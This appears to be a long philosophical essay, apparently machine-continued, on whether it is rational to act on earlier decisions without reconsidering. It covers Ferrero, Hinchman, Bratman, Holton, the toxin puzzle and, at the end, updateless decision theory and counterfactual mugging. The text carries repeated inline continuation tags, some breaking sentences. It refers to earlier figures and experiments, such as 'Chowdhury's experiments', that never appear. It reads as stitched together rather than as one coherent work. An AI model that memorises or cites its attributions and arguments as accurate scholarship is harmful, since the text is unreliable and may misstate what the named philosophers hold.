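Nefsky and Tenenbaum think someone can act autonomously on an earlier decision because the person who decided is the person who acts, and that no further explanation is needed. They examine several other explanations, including proposals by Velleman and the philosopher Sarah Paul that a decision gives the later self a new reason to act. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that new reasons can be coercive, as when a robber gives someone a reason to hand over her wallet. They think rational requirements don't explain it either. Suppose you refuse to do your neighbor's laundry because you are cleaning your house. He scatters his dirty clothes on your floor and blocks the doors, knowing that you won't consider the house clean until you have dealt with the clothes. Consistency now requires you to do his laundry or give up cleaning, but he has hardly left you free to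 act.

They grant that Ferrero's account avoids this problem, because the later self relies on the decision only if she recognizes that it came from good deliberation. They object that the account treats an earlier decision too much like expert advice, applies to too few cases, and implies that something is wrong with harmless rechecking.

To show what it would be like to follow an earlier self's decision as expert advice, they imagine someone who decides in a park to take up Tai Chi. A stray baseball immediately knocks her out, and she wakes with no intention to sign up and no memory of deciding to. If she later remembers the decision but not her reasons, and signs up because of that memory alone, she is treating her earlier self as an expert. Ordinarily, however, a person's intention persists until she acts on it.

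This does seem to be how the traveler gets to the station. But imagine another traveler who has lost her intention and finds a diary note saying she decided on the early train. If both misread the timetable on Monday, they make the same mistake when they board, and if both get an alert, both should think again. A persisting intention explains what moves the first traveler to act, but whether she should rely on it seems to depend on the same facts as whether the second should rely on her note. Ferrero also makes the earlier self an unusual sort of expert, since she has to judge by the later self's own values.

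The objection about scope uses the example of the person who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch. By noon she probably knows better what she would enjoy, and she often changes her mind about lunch when she reconsiders. She therefore fails at least one of Ferrero's conditions, and probably two. Yet she seems perfectly autonomous when she orders the burrito.

Ferrero could reply that if an agent often changes her mind, the options are probably about equally good, and she would conclude the same if she thought about it again. She can then rely on that conclusion and stick with her earlier choice, as the traveler does with his seat. This reply works when the options really are close, but it doesn't cover someone who by noon would clearly prefer soup if she thought about it, but never does. She may still be acting autonomously, in that nobody is manipulating her, but that doesn't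 show that she was right not to check her decision.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum point out that if someone has decided to have a burrito for lunch, thinking about lunch on the way there may be no worse a use of her mind than humming "The Wheels on the Bus". If so, it is hard to believe that she has a reason not to reconsider. But Ferrero says that an agent can always set her earlier decision aside and deliberate in full. On this reading, the decision permits her to exclude her other reasons but doesn't require her to. That fits the burrito case well, although "reason" is then a slightly odd word for what the decision gives her.

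Nefsky and Tenenbaum's most general argument is that a delay between decision and action makes no difference to autonomy. If someone decides to bake a cake and starts right away, further thought might have changed her mind, but nobody concludes that she isn't acting autonomously. They make a similar point about temptation. A person whose wedding ring has fallen into a cold, deep pool may dive for it and refuse to weigh the pros and cons of going on, because she suspects that the cold would corrupt her judgment. She avoids deliberation for the same reason as someone who sticks to last night's resolution, but she made no decision in advance. They add that being guided by one's own judgment always takes some time, so even someone who sees a person as a series of momentary selves must allow that autonomy extends beyond a single moment.

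These parallels give good reason to think that the traveler's autonomy needs no special explanation. But whether she may board without checking is a separate question, because her decision can go out of date during the delay. Very little can change between deciding to bake a cake and reaching for the flour, but between Monday and Thursday the railway can close the line, and the traveler can learn something new or change her mind about what she wants.

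### How can she know that the conditions hold?

Ferrero's conditions would not help the traveler if she had to deliberate about the trip to find out whether she met them. She can usually check three of them without comparing the train with the car, by remembering whether she was in a fit state to decide on Monday, judging whether she is better placed to decide now, and noticing any major change in what she cares about.

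The traveler can often infer that she would reach the same verdict, although this looks harder to know because the obvious way to find out is to deliberate again. Someone who has carefully added a column of figures can expect the same total without redoing the sum, provided that nobody has changed the figures. Similarly, if the traveler deliberated well on Monday and nothing relevant has changed, she can expect the same verdict.

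It can be hard for a later self to know whether anything relevant has changed. If someone chose the train because parking is scarce, a large new car park should make her reconsider. But if she has forgotten why she chose the train, she may read about the car park and see no connection with her plans. As Ferrero allows, she can rely on a decision after forgetting her reasons, but she will then be worse at recognizing when to stop. The hotel-booking agent in Chowdhury's experiments likewise needed a record of what each result depended on.

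Ferrero notes that someone who investigates a possible ground for doubt hasn't yet reopened the decision. If she finds nothing wrong, she still acts on the original decision, however long the investigation took. That description may be accurate, but it means she can act on an earlier decision without saving any effort. If a new comparison on Thursday takes the traveler 4 units of effort, and establishing that she was in a fit state to decide on Monday takes 6, she would have done better to start again.

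Ferrero doesn't expect people to check the conditions one by one. They normally accept an earlier decision by not questioning it, and have only a rough sense of what would make it unreliable. The traveler doesn't need to be certain that the conditions hold, either. She only needs to be justified in assuming that they do, and he thinks that people normally are.

### Trust and entitlement

Hinchman argues in *Trust and Will* that a person can be justified in accepting her earlier decision without positive evidence that the judgment behind it was reliable. It is enough that she has no significant evidence that it was unreliable, and that she would stop trusting it if she found some. He thinks that always demanding positive evidence would be a kind of self-alienation, in which she treats her own judgment as an instrument whose readings she has to verify. It would also lead to a regress, since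 each assessment of her judgment would itself need assessing.

Hinchman (2017), in *What On Earth Was I Thinking*, uses this self-trust to explain why intentions are stable. The traveler keeps her intention because she still regards the self who formed it as speaking for her, and she aims to avoid later regretting that she trusted that self.

People can doubt different parts of their deliberation, as Hinchman shows with voters who have decided to support a candidate. While waiting to vote, Amy hears new arguments, confirms them on her phone and changes her mind because she now doubts her reasoning. Annie hears someone describe overcoming the political loyalties they were raised with, and recognizes herself in the story. She still thinks she assessed every consideration correctly, but she doubts her sense of when to stop reasoning and wonders whether she was too quick to feel that she had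 considered enough. The traveler could have Annie's doubt if she remembered that she always stops looking as soon as she finds a train she likes. She would then have reason to question her decision even if every comparison she made was correct.

Ferrero agrees that the later self should trust a trustworthy earlier self, but he thinks this leaves out what makes the earlier self trustworthy. Trust explains how the traveler relies on her decision, by setting her other reasons aside, but not why this decision deserves such treatment when one made in a rage does not. His four conditions are meant to explain that difference. He does accept a criticism Hinchman made in 2003 of a simpler evidential view, on which the later self merely predicts what she would decide in her present state, including any defects. The idealized test avoids this criticism because she must be able to see the imagined deliberation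 as her own thinking at its best, given her limits.

The two views are compatible if Hinchman is describing how the traveler should rely on her decision and Ferrero is describing what makes it worth relying on. They differ over whether expected agreement ultimately justifies her reliance, and Hinchman's weaker requirement seems too easy to satisfy. Someone who never checks how her decisions turn out will have little evidence against them. She might be willing to respond to such evidence if she had it, even though her judgment about trains is terrible.

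Heeney (2019), by contrast, argues in *Diachronic agency and practical entitlement* that a decision doesn't give the later self a new reason. If the traveler decided rationally on Monday, her deliberation gave her a warrant for taking the train, and the sequence from deliberation to action preserves it. On Thursday she therefore has an entitlement to take the train rather than a justification based on a further reason. Philosophers often use "entitlement" for a warrant that someone can have without being able to produce an argument for it, which would suit a traveler who boards without thinking about her own reliability.

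"Entitlement" also seems a better name than "reason" because it allows her to board without checking but doesn't forbid her to check. The entitlement can't make a bad plan reasonable, because someone who decided irrationally has no warrant to preserve. But even a warrant that was good on Monday may not last until Thursday. If the traveler gets an alert about the line or changes her mind about what matters, she can hardly still be entitled to take the train. An account of what ends the entitlement would probably need something close to Ferrero's conditions.

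On all three views, the traveler can normally board without first proving that her decision was sound, as long as she would respond to signs of trouble. Seeing no such signs supports her decision more strongly the more likely she was to see them if there were trouble. With the earlier figures for her phone alert, the chance that the train has become the wrong choice is 0.1, and it falls to about 0.02 if she hears nothing. If her phone has been off all night, hearing nothing leaves the chance at 0.1.

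## Does a good habit of not reconsidering make the single act rational?

The traveler usually boards her train without asking whether to reconsider, because out of habit the question doesn't come up. Bratman therefore starts with such habits and argues from them that what she does is rational.

In his two-tier account, he judges a habit by its long-run consequences, and a single unreflective failure to reconsider by the habit that produced it.

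### From the habit to the act

Bratman assumes that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying one's rational desires. A habit of reconsideration is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of those desires exceeds "an appropriate threshold", so it needn't be the best habit the agent could have. He focuses on habits for handling news that counts against a plan but doesn't make it impossible.

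His argument, applied to the traveler, goes like this:

1. On Monday it was reasonable for her to decide on the early train.
2. Since then her habits have led her to leave the decision alone, without deliberating about whether to do so.
3. Those habits are reasonable.
4. If reasonable habits lead someone to leave a decision alone in this way, it is reasonable of her to leave it alone.
5. So on Thursday it is reasonable for her still to intend to take the train, and reasonable for her to take it.

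The fourth step, from a good habit to a rational act, is easy to accept in ordinary cases. On the earlier figures, her phone gives no alert on 83 trips in 100, and on two of those the train has become the wrong choice. On the platform, she can't tell those two trips from the other 81. She has the same evidence every time and handles it the same way, so it would be odd to call her rational on 81 trips and irrational on two. The premise also gives Bratman the result he wants, that someone can reasonably act on an intention she would reasonably have abandoned if she had reconsidered.

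The step from a good habit to a rational act is less secure when the traveler can see that this occasion is different. Because Bratman also counts the benefits of coordination, a good habit can lead her to leave a decision alone when she would do better to rethink it. Rethinking on every alert cost her 2.08 per trip, and never rethinking cost her 3. Suppose that a colleague won't offer to collect her if he knows that she rethinks her plans at every alert, and that a taxi costs her 1.5. Then the habit of rethinking on every alert costs her 3.58 per trip, more than the 3 for a habit of ignoring alerts.

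Now an alert goes off, and nobody would find out if she made an exception. The chance that the train is the wrong choice is about 0.47, so reconsidering would gain her 0.47 × 20 − 4, or about 5.4, on average. Her habit is still the better one to have, but following it today means giving up that gain.

### Smart's charge of rule-worship

J. J. C. Smart made a similar objection to rule utilitarianism, the theory that we should judge rules by their consequences and single acts by whether they conform to the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises generally has good consequences, but breaking one promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would do more good than keeping it. A rule utilitarian has to say that breaking it is still wrong. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship". If someone accepts the rule only because of its good consequences, it is hard to see how she can ignore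 the better consequences of breaking it.

Bratman points out that this is mainly a problem for what he calls reflective agents, who look for a justification both for the rules they follow and for their individual acts. An agent that had the habit but never asked what it was for wouldn't experience any conflict. But Bratman wants his theory to apply to reflective people, so he has to answer the objection.

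Bratman limits when these habits apply, rather than relying on every reasonable habit to include an escape clause for cases where the agent obviously should reconsider. He thinks reasonable habits will normally include one, but he can't guarantee it, since a habit without the clause might sometimes have better consequences. Suppose the alert reports a delay that would bring the traveler in halfway through the meeting, and she sees at once that switching to the car is worth the trouble. Bratman holds that this obliges her to reconsider, just as a cancellation would, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment. Her habits no longer apply, so their good long-run effects can't justify getting on the train.

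The restriction follows fairly naturally from the reasons for relying on habits. The traveler follows her habit because she can't easily find out which trips are the exceptions. The habit's average results are a good guide as long as this trip looks like any other. If she can already see that it is an exception, the average is no longer a good guide, and ignoring what she sees saves her no further effort.

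Bratman's exception doesn't apply when the alert is vague and the chance that the train is wrong is 0.47, because it isn't obvious that the traveler would change her plan. If she has the habit of ignoring alerts, then on his account she is still reasonable to board, even though she would gain by thinking again. Bratman could reply that someone who hasn't worked out these figures can't know that she would gain. This is a good reply for most travelers, but not for one who has done the arithmetic.

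His reason for saving effort also doesn't extend to coordination. The colleague offers to collect her because he expects her to keep to her plan even when she could gain by changing it. If she makes an exception whenever it is obviously worthwhile, and the colleague knows this, the habit becomes less useful to her.

### Should a justified policy cover the obvious cases too?

Edward McClennen, a philosopher who worked on choices that unfold over time, argued that Bratman's own account leads to "resolute choice", which McClennen defended in a 1990 book. A resolute agent adopts a plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if her other reasons at the time of action are against it. Bratman judges habits partly by how they help people coordinate, and a person has to coordinate with her later selves as well as with her colleagues. Sometimes she can get a benefit only if her later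 self will stick to the plan when doing so no longer benefits her. A policy of sticking to such plans would then have the kind of justification that Bratman accepts.

According to Bratman, McClennen defends a policy of not reconsidering only if both the self who adopts the plan and the self who carries it out can reasonably expect to benefit from the policy. This condition applies to the policy as a whole, so the later self may still lose by following it on a particular occasion.

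Bratman places the two positions on a map of six views about why an intention should be stable.

| What makes an intention stable | Should the agent keep it when dropping it would obviously be better? |
|---|---|
| Only her reasons for the intended action | No |
| Those reasons, together with the cost of reconsidering | No |
| Habits that aim to trigger reconsideration only when it is worth its cost | No |
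| The same habits, judged also by their effects on coordination (Bratman's view) | No |
| Bratman's view without the exception for obvious cases (McClennen's view, as Bratman reads him) | Yes, if the justified policy covers the case |
| Something in the nature of intention itself | Depends on what that is |

Bratman thinks McClennen's view attributes two incompatible beliefs to the agent. She believes that her habit of not reconsidering is justified by its consequences, and also that she shouldn't reconsider now, despite an overwhelming argument from consequences for doing so. Bratman doesn't see how she could dismiss consequences here if she takes them seriously enough to choose her habits by them.

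### Designing a planner, and Smith's reply

These two thoughts need not belong to the same person. Someone who designs an artificial planner can choose whatever strategy of reconsideration works best over the long run and build it in. The designer reasons about consequences only when choosing the strategy, and doesn't have to carry it out against her own judgment. Bratman therefore conjectures that the unrestricted view may be right for AI design, even though the restricted one is right for reflective people. If Rosie, the repair robot, did better over a year by never abandoning a job halfway through, its designer could give it that policy with no exceptions.

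Smith (1992), in *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, rejects this division between people and machines. He grants that intentions are stable, but explains their stability as a by-product of scheduling. Any real system takes time to reason, so it has to order its reasoning tasks. While it works on one question, its answers to the others stay as they were. The traveler's plan to take the train stays in place simply because she is busy working out where she left her keys. Even the most cautious agent in Tileworld, which plans again before every step, keeps its old plan until the new one is ready.

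Smith also denies that people can override all their rules of reasoning by reflecting on them. If he is right, people are in Rosie's position with at least some of their rules, and their ability to reflect doesn't distinguish them from artificial reasoners in the way Bratman's conjecture requires.

Scheduling explains short-term stability well, but it explains the time between Monday and Thursday much less well. The traveler has several idle evenings in which she could compare the train with the car again, so a full schedule doesn't stop her. Something must give that question a low priority, and we can then ask whether that priority is a good one to have, which is what Bratman was asking about habits. Smith's doubt about the division between people and machines is more persuasive. Bratman's contrast is between designing an agent and being one. An artificial agent that asked for a justification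 of its own policies would face Smart's problem as much as a person does, and a person who trains herself into a habit she can no longer override has become something like her own designer.

### Temptation

So far the traveler has mostly failed to reconsider because she hasn't reflected. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, considers people who do reflect and come to disagree with their earlier decision. Someone going to a party tonight thinks this morning that drinking heavily there would be a bad idea. She knows that she will think differently at the party, and that tomorrow she will agree with this morning's view and regret it if she drank heavily. She resolves to have only one glass.

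Thinking longer at the party won't help her. Suppose that this morning she would have rated the evening at 10 with one glass and 4 with several, and that she will give the same ratings tomorrow, but at the party she rates it at 6 with one glass and 9 with several. If she reconsiders at the party, she will almost certainly change her mind. The change is a gain of 3 by her ratings at the party and a loss of 6 by her ratings in the morning. She can't use the value of computation to decide whether to think again until she knows which ratings to use. If thinking took less effort, it would only be easier for her to persuade herself to have another glass.

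Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe two simple responses to the case of a woman tempted at a party to break a resolution, and a problem with each. One is to judge by her ratings at the party, but then she will give in. The other is to judge by her ratings when she made the resolution, but then at the party she looks like a machine locked into a program.

### Holton's defense of resolve

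In his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention formed in order to hold out against contrary inclinations one expects to have. He holds that weakness of will consists in giving up one's resolutions too readily. Philosophers have more often equated it with acting against one's own judgment about what is best, but Holton points out that people who give in to an ordinary temptation have typically changed their judgment by then. The guest who pours a third glass probably thinks at that moment that it is a good idea. Ferrero (2012), in a review also titled *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, agrees with Holton that the two failings are different and that resisting temptation takes both resolutions and willpower, but doubts some of the details.

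On Holton's account, a resolution gives the guest reason not to reopen the question. If she never deliberates about a second glass, she never reaches the corrupted verdict and so doesn't have to act against it. This resembles Bratman's habits of not reconsidering, and his restricted account seems to allow it. He holds that an obvious case for changing a plan obliges her to reconsider only if she has no special reason to distrust her judgment. She has known since this morning that the party would change her judgment for a few hours, which is a very good reason to distrust it.

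But people often do reconsider. Bratman, following Sarah Paul's review of Holton, objects that a defense of not reconsidering doesn't help someone who already has. The guest has reconsidered and concluded in favor of the third glass.

Another objection is about how a resolution is supposed to keep the question closed. According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Holton takes a resolution to be a pair of intentions, such as one to have a single glass and a second not to let contrary inclinations defeat the first. The paper objects that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily. A guest who no longer sees why she should stop at one glass may no longer see why she should protect her intention to stop. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) extends the objection to accounts that replace the second intention with a desire. Even if she has independent reasons for the added intention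 or desire, temptation makes her reasons for drinking so vivid that those independent reasons won't be enough to stop her. Both objections seem right about the psychology of resolutions, but they don't show that she would be irrational to keep her resolution if she managed to.

*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) offers a defense for someone who has already changed her judgment. She can treat the conflict as a disagreement with her past self. Suppose that one of the two evenings is better, that her judgment is right nine times out of ten in the morning and six times out of ten at the party, and that her errors at the two times are independent. The two judgments conflict with probability (0.9 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.42. The probability that they conflict and the morning judgment is right is 0.36, so when they conflict, the morning judgment has about an 86% chance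 of being right.

That is a strong reason to stop at one glass if the two judgments are about the same thing. If she cares more about the party tonight than she did this morning, the morning judgment may have no mistake to correct. Bratman has further doubts about smoothing out differences between one's judgments at different times. At the party, the guest thinks her earlier and later judgments are the mistaken ones. The argument for stopping also uses only what she thought this morning, so it would work just as well if she had made no resolution.

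### Anticipated regret

Bratman's earlier solution, as the MIT notes summarize it, adds a no-regret condition, which requires that the guest will be glad at "plan's end" if she sticks to her resolution and will regret it if she doesn't. The party case meets both requirements because she will agree with her resolution again tomorrow.

The second part matters because people often become glad of whatever they did. Suppose someone resolves to stay at her firm and is then tempted by a job abroad. If she stays, she will grow attached to her colleagues and be glad she stayed, but if she leaves, she will make a life abroad and be glad of that instead. Her future gladness about staying is not a reason to stay, because she wouldn't regret leaving.

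It is less clear why the opinion of tomorrow's self should have so much authority. The guest at the party could say that it is just another self's point of view. Hinchman, who explains stability by self-trust, argues in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) that there is a counterexample to Bratman's account. He keeps the idea of a later self who looks back on both the decision and the action, but this later self considers whether the guest was right to trust the self who made the resolution, not just whether the evening went well.

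Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why a person's perspective at the time of action shouldn't settle what is rational for her. He answers that a person who commits herself expects her later self to be swept along by taking part in a narrative. That may well describe how people stick to their intentions. But someone can also be swept along by the story of a wild night out, so the account needs to explain which story she should follow.

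### Governing oneself over time

Millgram explains Bratman's next move as a response to rule-worship. If limits on thinking justify only a general policy of leaving plans alone, they give someone no reason to stick with her plan when she can see that changing it would be better. Bratman therefore looked for a reason that applies on each occasion, and found it in the value of governing one's own life.

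In his 2017 essay, Bratman says that a person governs herself at a particular time if a coherent practical standpoint, made up of her concerns, plans and policies, guides what she does. Governing herself over time requires this at each stage, and also that the stages connect. Bratman models these connections on people acting together. Two people painting a house each intend that they paint it partly through the other's intention, and they fit their detailed plans together. Someone preparing for an interview is related to her later self in a similar way. In the afternoon she decides how to answer questions, expecting to follow through in the evening because of the intention she will still have then, and in the evening she fills in the plan. Bratman says that she acts "together" with herself, but he makes clear that this is a metaphor and that there is only one agent.

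These connections can break without any temptation, as they do for a young man described by Sartre. He has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he can't compare the values of the two options. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself both times. But in Bratman's view, this "shuffling" between the options makes him govern his life less fully over time, and keeping to his first decision would not have.

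At the party, neither option looks like self-governance, because the guest acts against her present judgment if she stops at one glass and breaks with her morning plan if she keeps drinking. Bratman's solution is to add to her standpoint the aim of governing her own life over time. If this aim matters enough to her, then her standpoint at the party, taken as a whole, favors one glass, and her judgment can change back.

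The end supports keeping the resolution only if her whole standpoint, including the support the end itself would provide, would favor keeping it. Suppose the end would add 4 to her rating of 6 for one glass. The total of 10 exceeds 9, so keeping the resolution would count as governing herself both now and over time, and the end supports it. If the end would add only 2, the total of 8 is less than 9. Keeping the resolution would then go against her own standpoint and wouldn't be self-governance of any kind. Bratman accepts that this sometimes happens and that willpower doesn't always express self-governance.

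Bratman considered whether ends other than self-governance might serve the same purpose. Jordan Howard Sobel suggested that an agent might especially value steadfastness, but Bratman worries that this amounts to caring about tidiness for its own sake. Thomas Kelly suggested that people may want to redeem their earlier sacrifices, but someone who resolved this morning to drink one glass hasn't sacrificed anything yet. Bratman thinks self-governance is an end that applies widely and is worth having.

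Millgram doubts that the aim of governing one's own life is so common. The popularity of romance novels and thrillers suggests that many people long for passions or events to sweep them away. People also have children, take jobs that leave them at an employer's mercy, and use their phones to rearrange their plans by the minute. Millgram also mentions a battalion commander who carries out someone else's orders. If the commander makes a mess of his plans, he seems irrational for the same reason as anyone else, although he isn't trying to govern his own life.

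These are good objections to self-governance as a general basis for the rationality of planning, but they are weaker against Bratman's treatment of the party. A guest who cares about running her own life has a reason to stop at one glass, and she still has that reason after she reconsiders. But it depends on her already caring about this, so a guest who would be happy to get carried away that evening doesn't have it.

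### The toxin puzzle

In a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending to drink something that will make them sick but won't kill them. Suppose he makes the offer to the traveler. If at midnight she intends to drink it the next afternoon, he will put the money in her account in the morning. She doesn't have to drink it, and she will know in the morning whether she has been paid.

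By the afternoon, she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that, so she will have no reason to drink it. She already knows this at midnight, and it is hard to intend to do something when you expect to have no reason to do it and every reason not to. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide agreement that ordinary rational people couldn't form the intention just by deciding to, and names David Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters.

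Mintoff discusses Sobel's version of the puzzle, in which the intended act is harmless. Someone offers you a nickel now if you now intend to hand him the red pencil in five minutes, and you may keep the nickel whatever you do with the pencil. It seems that a rational person could form the intention and collect the nickel. The payment depends only on the intention, as it does in the toxin case, so that can't be what makes intending to drink the toxin so hard. The difference is that the toxin will make the traveler sick, while you have no reason not to hand over the pencil.

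Gauthier's case for carrying out such intentions is clearest in a farming example from *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994). Two neighbors have crops that ripen a week apart, and both do better if they harvest together. The farmer whose crops ripen first wants help and is willing to offer help in return. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbor has helped him, helping her will only leave him worse off. She knows this and will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will help her in return, and he is bad at faking sincerity.

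Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, harvesting together 8, and taking her help without returning it 10. He can't plan to get 10, because to sincerely assure her that he'll return the help, he must intend to do it. The courses of action he can choose are therefore worth 8 and 5. Gauthier concludes that the farmer shouldn't judge each act only by what it leads to from then on, and that he has good reason to return the help because doing so is part of the best whole course of action he can choose.

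The same reasoning applies to the toxin. The traveler can't plan to form the intention to drink and then not drink. She can choose a course that brings her a million dollars and an afternoon of sickness, or one that brings her neither. The first is better, so drinking is part of the best course she can choose.

Gauthier imagines an objector who says that the farmer is rational to make himself believe he should return the help, but that the belief is false and returning the help is still irrational. Gauthier replies that a person's reasons depend on his aim, which here is that his life should go as well as possible. He finds it troubling if someone who always succeeds in acting on his reasons must expect his life to go less well than it could have. He admits that, because people deliberate at different times, no account of their reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always serve that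 aim best.

McClennen reaches the same conclusion by considering policies. In his version of the puzzle, a machine also tests whether the traveler will carry out her plan or reconsider and abandon it. Someone with a policy of sticking to such plans passes the test, collects the money and drinks, while someone without one gets nothing. McClennen regards this as a coordination problem between the self of the evening and the self of the next afternoon, and elsewhere writes of a fair bargain between them. Bratman objects that this can't be much of a bargain, since the earlier self will no longer be there to respond if the later one breaks it.

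Bratman's main reply to both is that the traveler's deliberation in the afternoon should concern the options she still has. She can be sick or not, and the money is the same either way. If she reconsiders, she should choose not to drink. She should also reconsider, because changing her plan is obviously worthwhile and she has no reason to distrust her judgment about being sick. A rational planner must suppose that carrying out her plan will be rational when the time comes, so she can't rationally make this plan at midnight, and she loses the million. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, likewise denies that a good reason for forming the intention carries over to drinking. He rejects both Gauthier's argument and a rival argument that treats the intention as a promise to oneself.

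Gauthier's argument depends on a step much like the one from habits to acts. He infers that an act is rational because it belongs to a beneficial plan or policy. When the traveler boards her train with no sign of trouble, the inference is plausible because she can't tell a good occasion from a bad one. But with the drink in front of her, she knows exactly what it will do to her and what she will get for it. Someone disposed to drink ends up richer than someone who isn't, which is a good reason to want the disposition. But Gauthier and McClennen need the premise that Smart questioned to show that drinking is also rational.

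The puzzle is also a problem for Bratman's appeal to self-governance. If caring about self-governance over time can tip the balance toward stopping at one glass, it could apparently do the same for drinking the toxin, since drinking would also connect the traveler's action with her earlier decision. Bratman distinguishes the cases by how the agent will see her action at the end of the plan, rather than by claiming that avoiding sickness always happens to matter more than having more wine. A guest who kept her resolution won't regret it the next day, but someone who drank the toxin will regret drinking it, so in drinking she isn't acting together with her later self. He thinks this later reflection counts because plans usually extend that far.

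This answer depends on an assumption about what the traveler would regret. Someone who admires resolute people might look back with satisfaction on the million and the bad afternoon. Bratman's account would then give her some reason to drink, unless he can show that her satisfaction is misplaced. To show that, he would have to fall back on his argument that she had nothing to gain by drinking.

### Cases that don't turn on saving thought

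Neither the party case nor the toxin case has much to do with limits on thinking. In the afternoon, the traveler can see in a moment that she would be better off not drinking. Reconsidering takes almost no effort (*c* is close to zero), she is almost certain to change her mind (*p* is close to one), and she would gain an afternoon without sickness (*G*). She should therefore reconsider, by the rule for the value of computation. If drinking is rational, it can't be because sticking to her plan saves her from having to think.

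The guest's problem at the party is that her judgment is unstable. Ferrero's frictionless deliberators avoid this problem only because their practical standpoint is stable. An agent who could think instantly but whose standpoint shifted could still be tempted, and she would just reach the wrong conclusion sooner. Limited thinking can make temptation worse, since a tired person may find it harder to remember why she made a resolution, but the guest would have the same problem if she weren't tired.

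A defense of delegation based on the time and effort that thinking takes may therefore be sound for the traveler on the platform without applying to the guest or the toxin. The traveler can rely on Monday's decision without supposing that she should keep every resolution, or drink something unpleasant because she once had a good reason to intend to. Rejecting McClennen's view of the toxin also does not give anyone grounds for reconsidering the train every morning.

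### Is there a separate norm of stability?

All these accounts are attempts to find a reason to keep an intention. Tenenbaum, who wants the theory of practical rationality to center on actions, doubts that there are any special rules for intentions. Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, groups him with Raz and Kolodny on this point.

A remark that Bratman quotes from Tenenbaum's paper *Reconsidering Intentions* suggests how this could work. Tenenbaum says that a norm that applies at one time "is not necessarily a time-slice norm". It may apply to a stretch of activity, such as writing a book or looking after one's mother, rather than to a single instant. Someone who starts a new book every month and never finishes one is writing a book and failing at it. We can criticize her for that without a rule requiring her to keep January's intention in February.

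Several of the earlier cases look different on this approach. Sartre's young man's shuffling is wrong because if he changes his mind every week, he will be no use to his mother or to the Free French. He may have done nothing wrong if he changes it only once, early on. The traveler who compares her options for the fifth time is wasting an evening that she wanted for something else. In the toxin case, drinking the toxin serves none of the agent's aims by the afternoon, so no norm on her actions would require her to drink it.

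The party case is harder to explain. If a guest wants all night to be fresh in the morning, but keeps having one more glass until she can't be, she fails at her own aim. But if she has stopped caring about the morning by ten o'clock, she no longer has that aim. Without a norm of stability, it is hard to say what mistake she makes at ten o'clock, even though she will regret it the next day. Bratman would say that she has given up some control over her own life. Someone who shares Tenenbaum's doubt could answer that changing what one cares about isn't always a mistake, and that when it is, the mistake lies in what she now cares about, not in dropping a plan.

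## Should a self that has computed less bind one that can compute more?

The traveler relies on Monday's decision because she did her thinking on Monday. Researchers in agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed agents, have studied the reverse case, in which an agent fixes its policy first and works out the relevant facts later. The argument for letting the self that knows less bind the self that knows more, foolish as that sounds, starts with a thought experiment about a coin.

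### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) involves Omega, an imaginary being that is always honest and can predict what anyone would do. Suppose Omega stops the traveler on the platform. It has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and it asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay after tails. She will never meet Omega again, and paying won't change anything else.

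If she considers only what will happen from now on, she should refuse, because paying leaves her $100 poorer and brings her nothing. But before the toss, her two possible policies had these expected values:

- Pay if asked: (0.5 × −$100) + (0.5 × $10,000) = $4,950
- Refuse: $0

If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused, which Ferrero would call precommitment. But she hears about the game only after the toss, so she has no contract or earlier decision to carry out.

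An updateless agent still pays. It works out which policy was best from an earlier standpoint, before it made the observations it is now responding to, and then follows that policy even if it has since learned that it would be better off doing something else. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes such an agent, which realizes that it would have liked to precommit itself and acts as though it had.

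In a reply to Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that an updateless agent, despite its name, can learn anything and reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. An updateless traveler, for example, has to know how the coin landed, because her policy is to pay only after tails.

One of Nesov's readers defends paying by imagining that the coin came up heads and Omega gave the traveler nothing, having predicted that she would refuse after tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so she should want to be that sort of person, and such a person pays when asked. The dispute in the toxin puzzle is over this last step, since a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it isn't rational.

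### From a coin to a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2009, Nesov replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega has found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid the $100 had it been even.

Someone who hasn't worked out the digit may think it equally likely to be odd or even, and then paying is again worth $4,950 on average. But the later self can find the answer just by taking the time to compute it, so the two selves may have seen exactly the same things and differ only in how much thinking they have done. The coin could have landed the other way, but the digit could not have been odd, so a traveler who pays gives up $100 for the sake of a situation that was never possible.

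*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) presents a case that makes it hard to accept that she should refuse. An AI has to write a successor program that will face Omega's offer, and the AI will receive whatever the successor wins or loses. The AI can't compute the digit, but its successor will be able to. The AI must specify whether the successor should pay if asked. Telling it to pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits as it would on coins should accept. If the digit is even, the successor then has to pay the $100, even though it can compute the digit and the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI is right to write a successor like this, it is hard to say why it shouldn't behave the same way itself.

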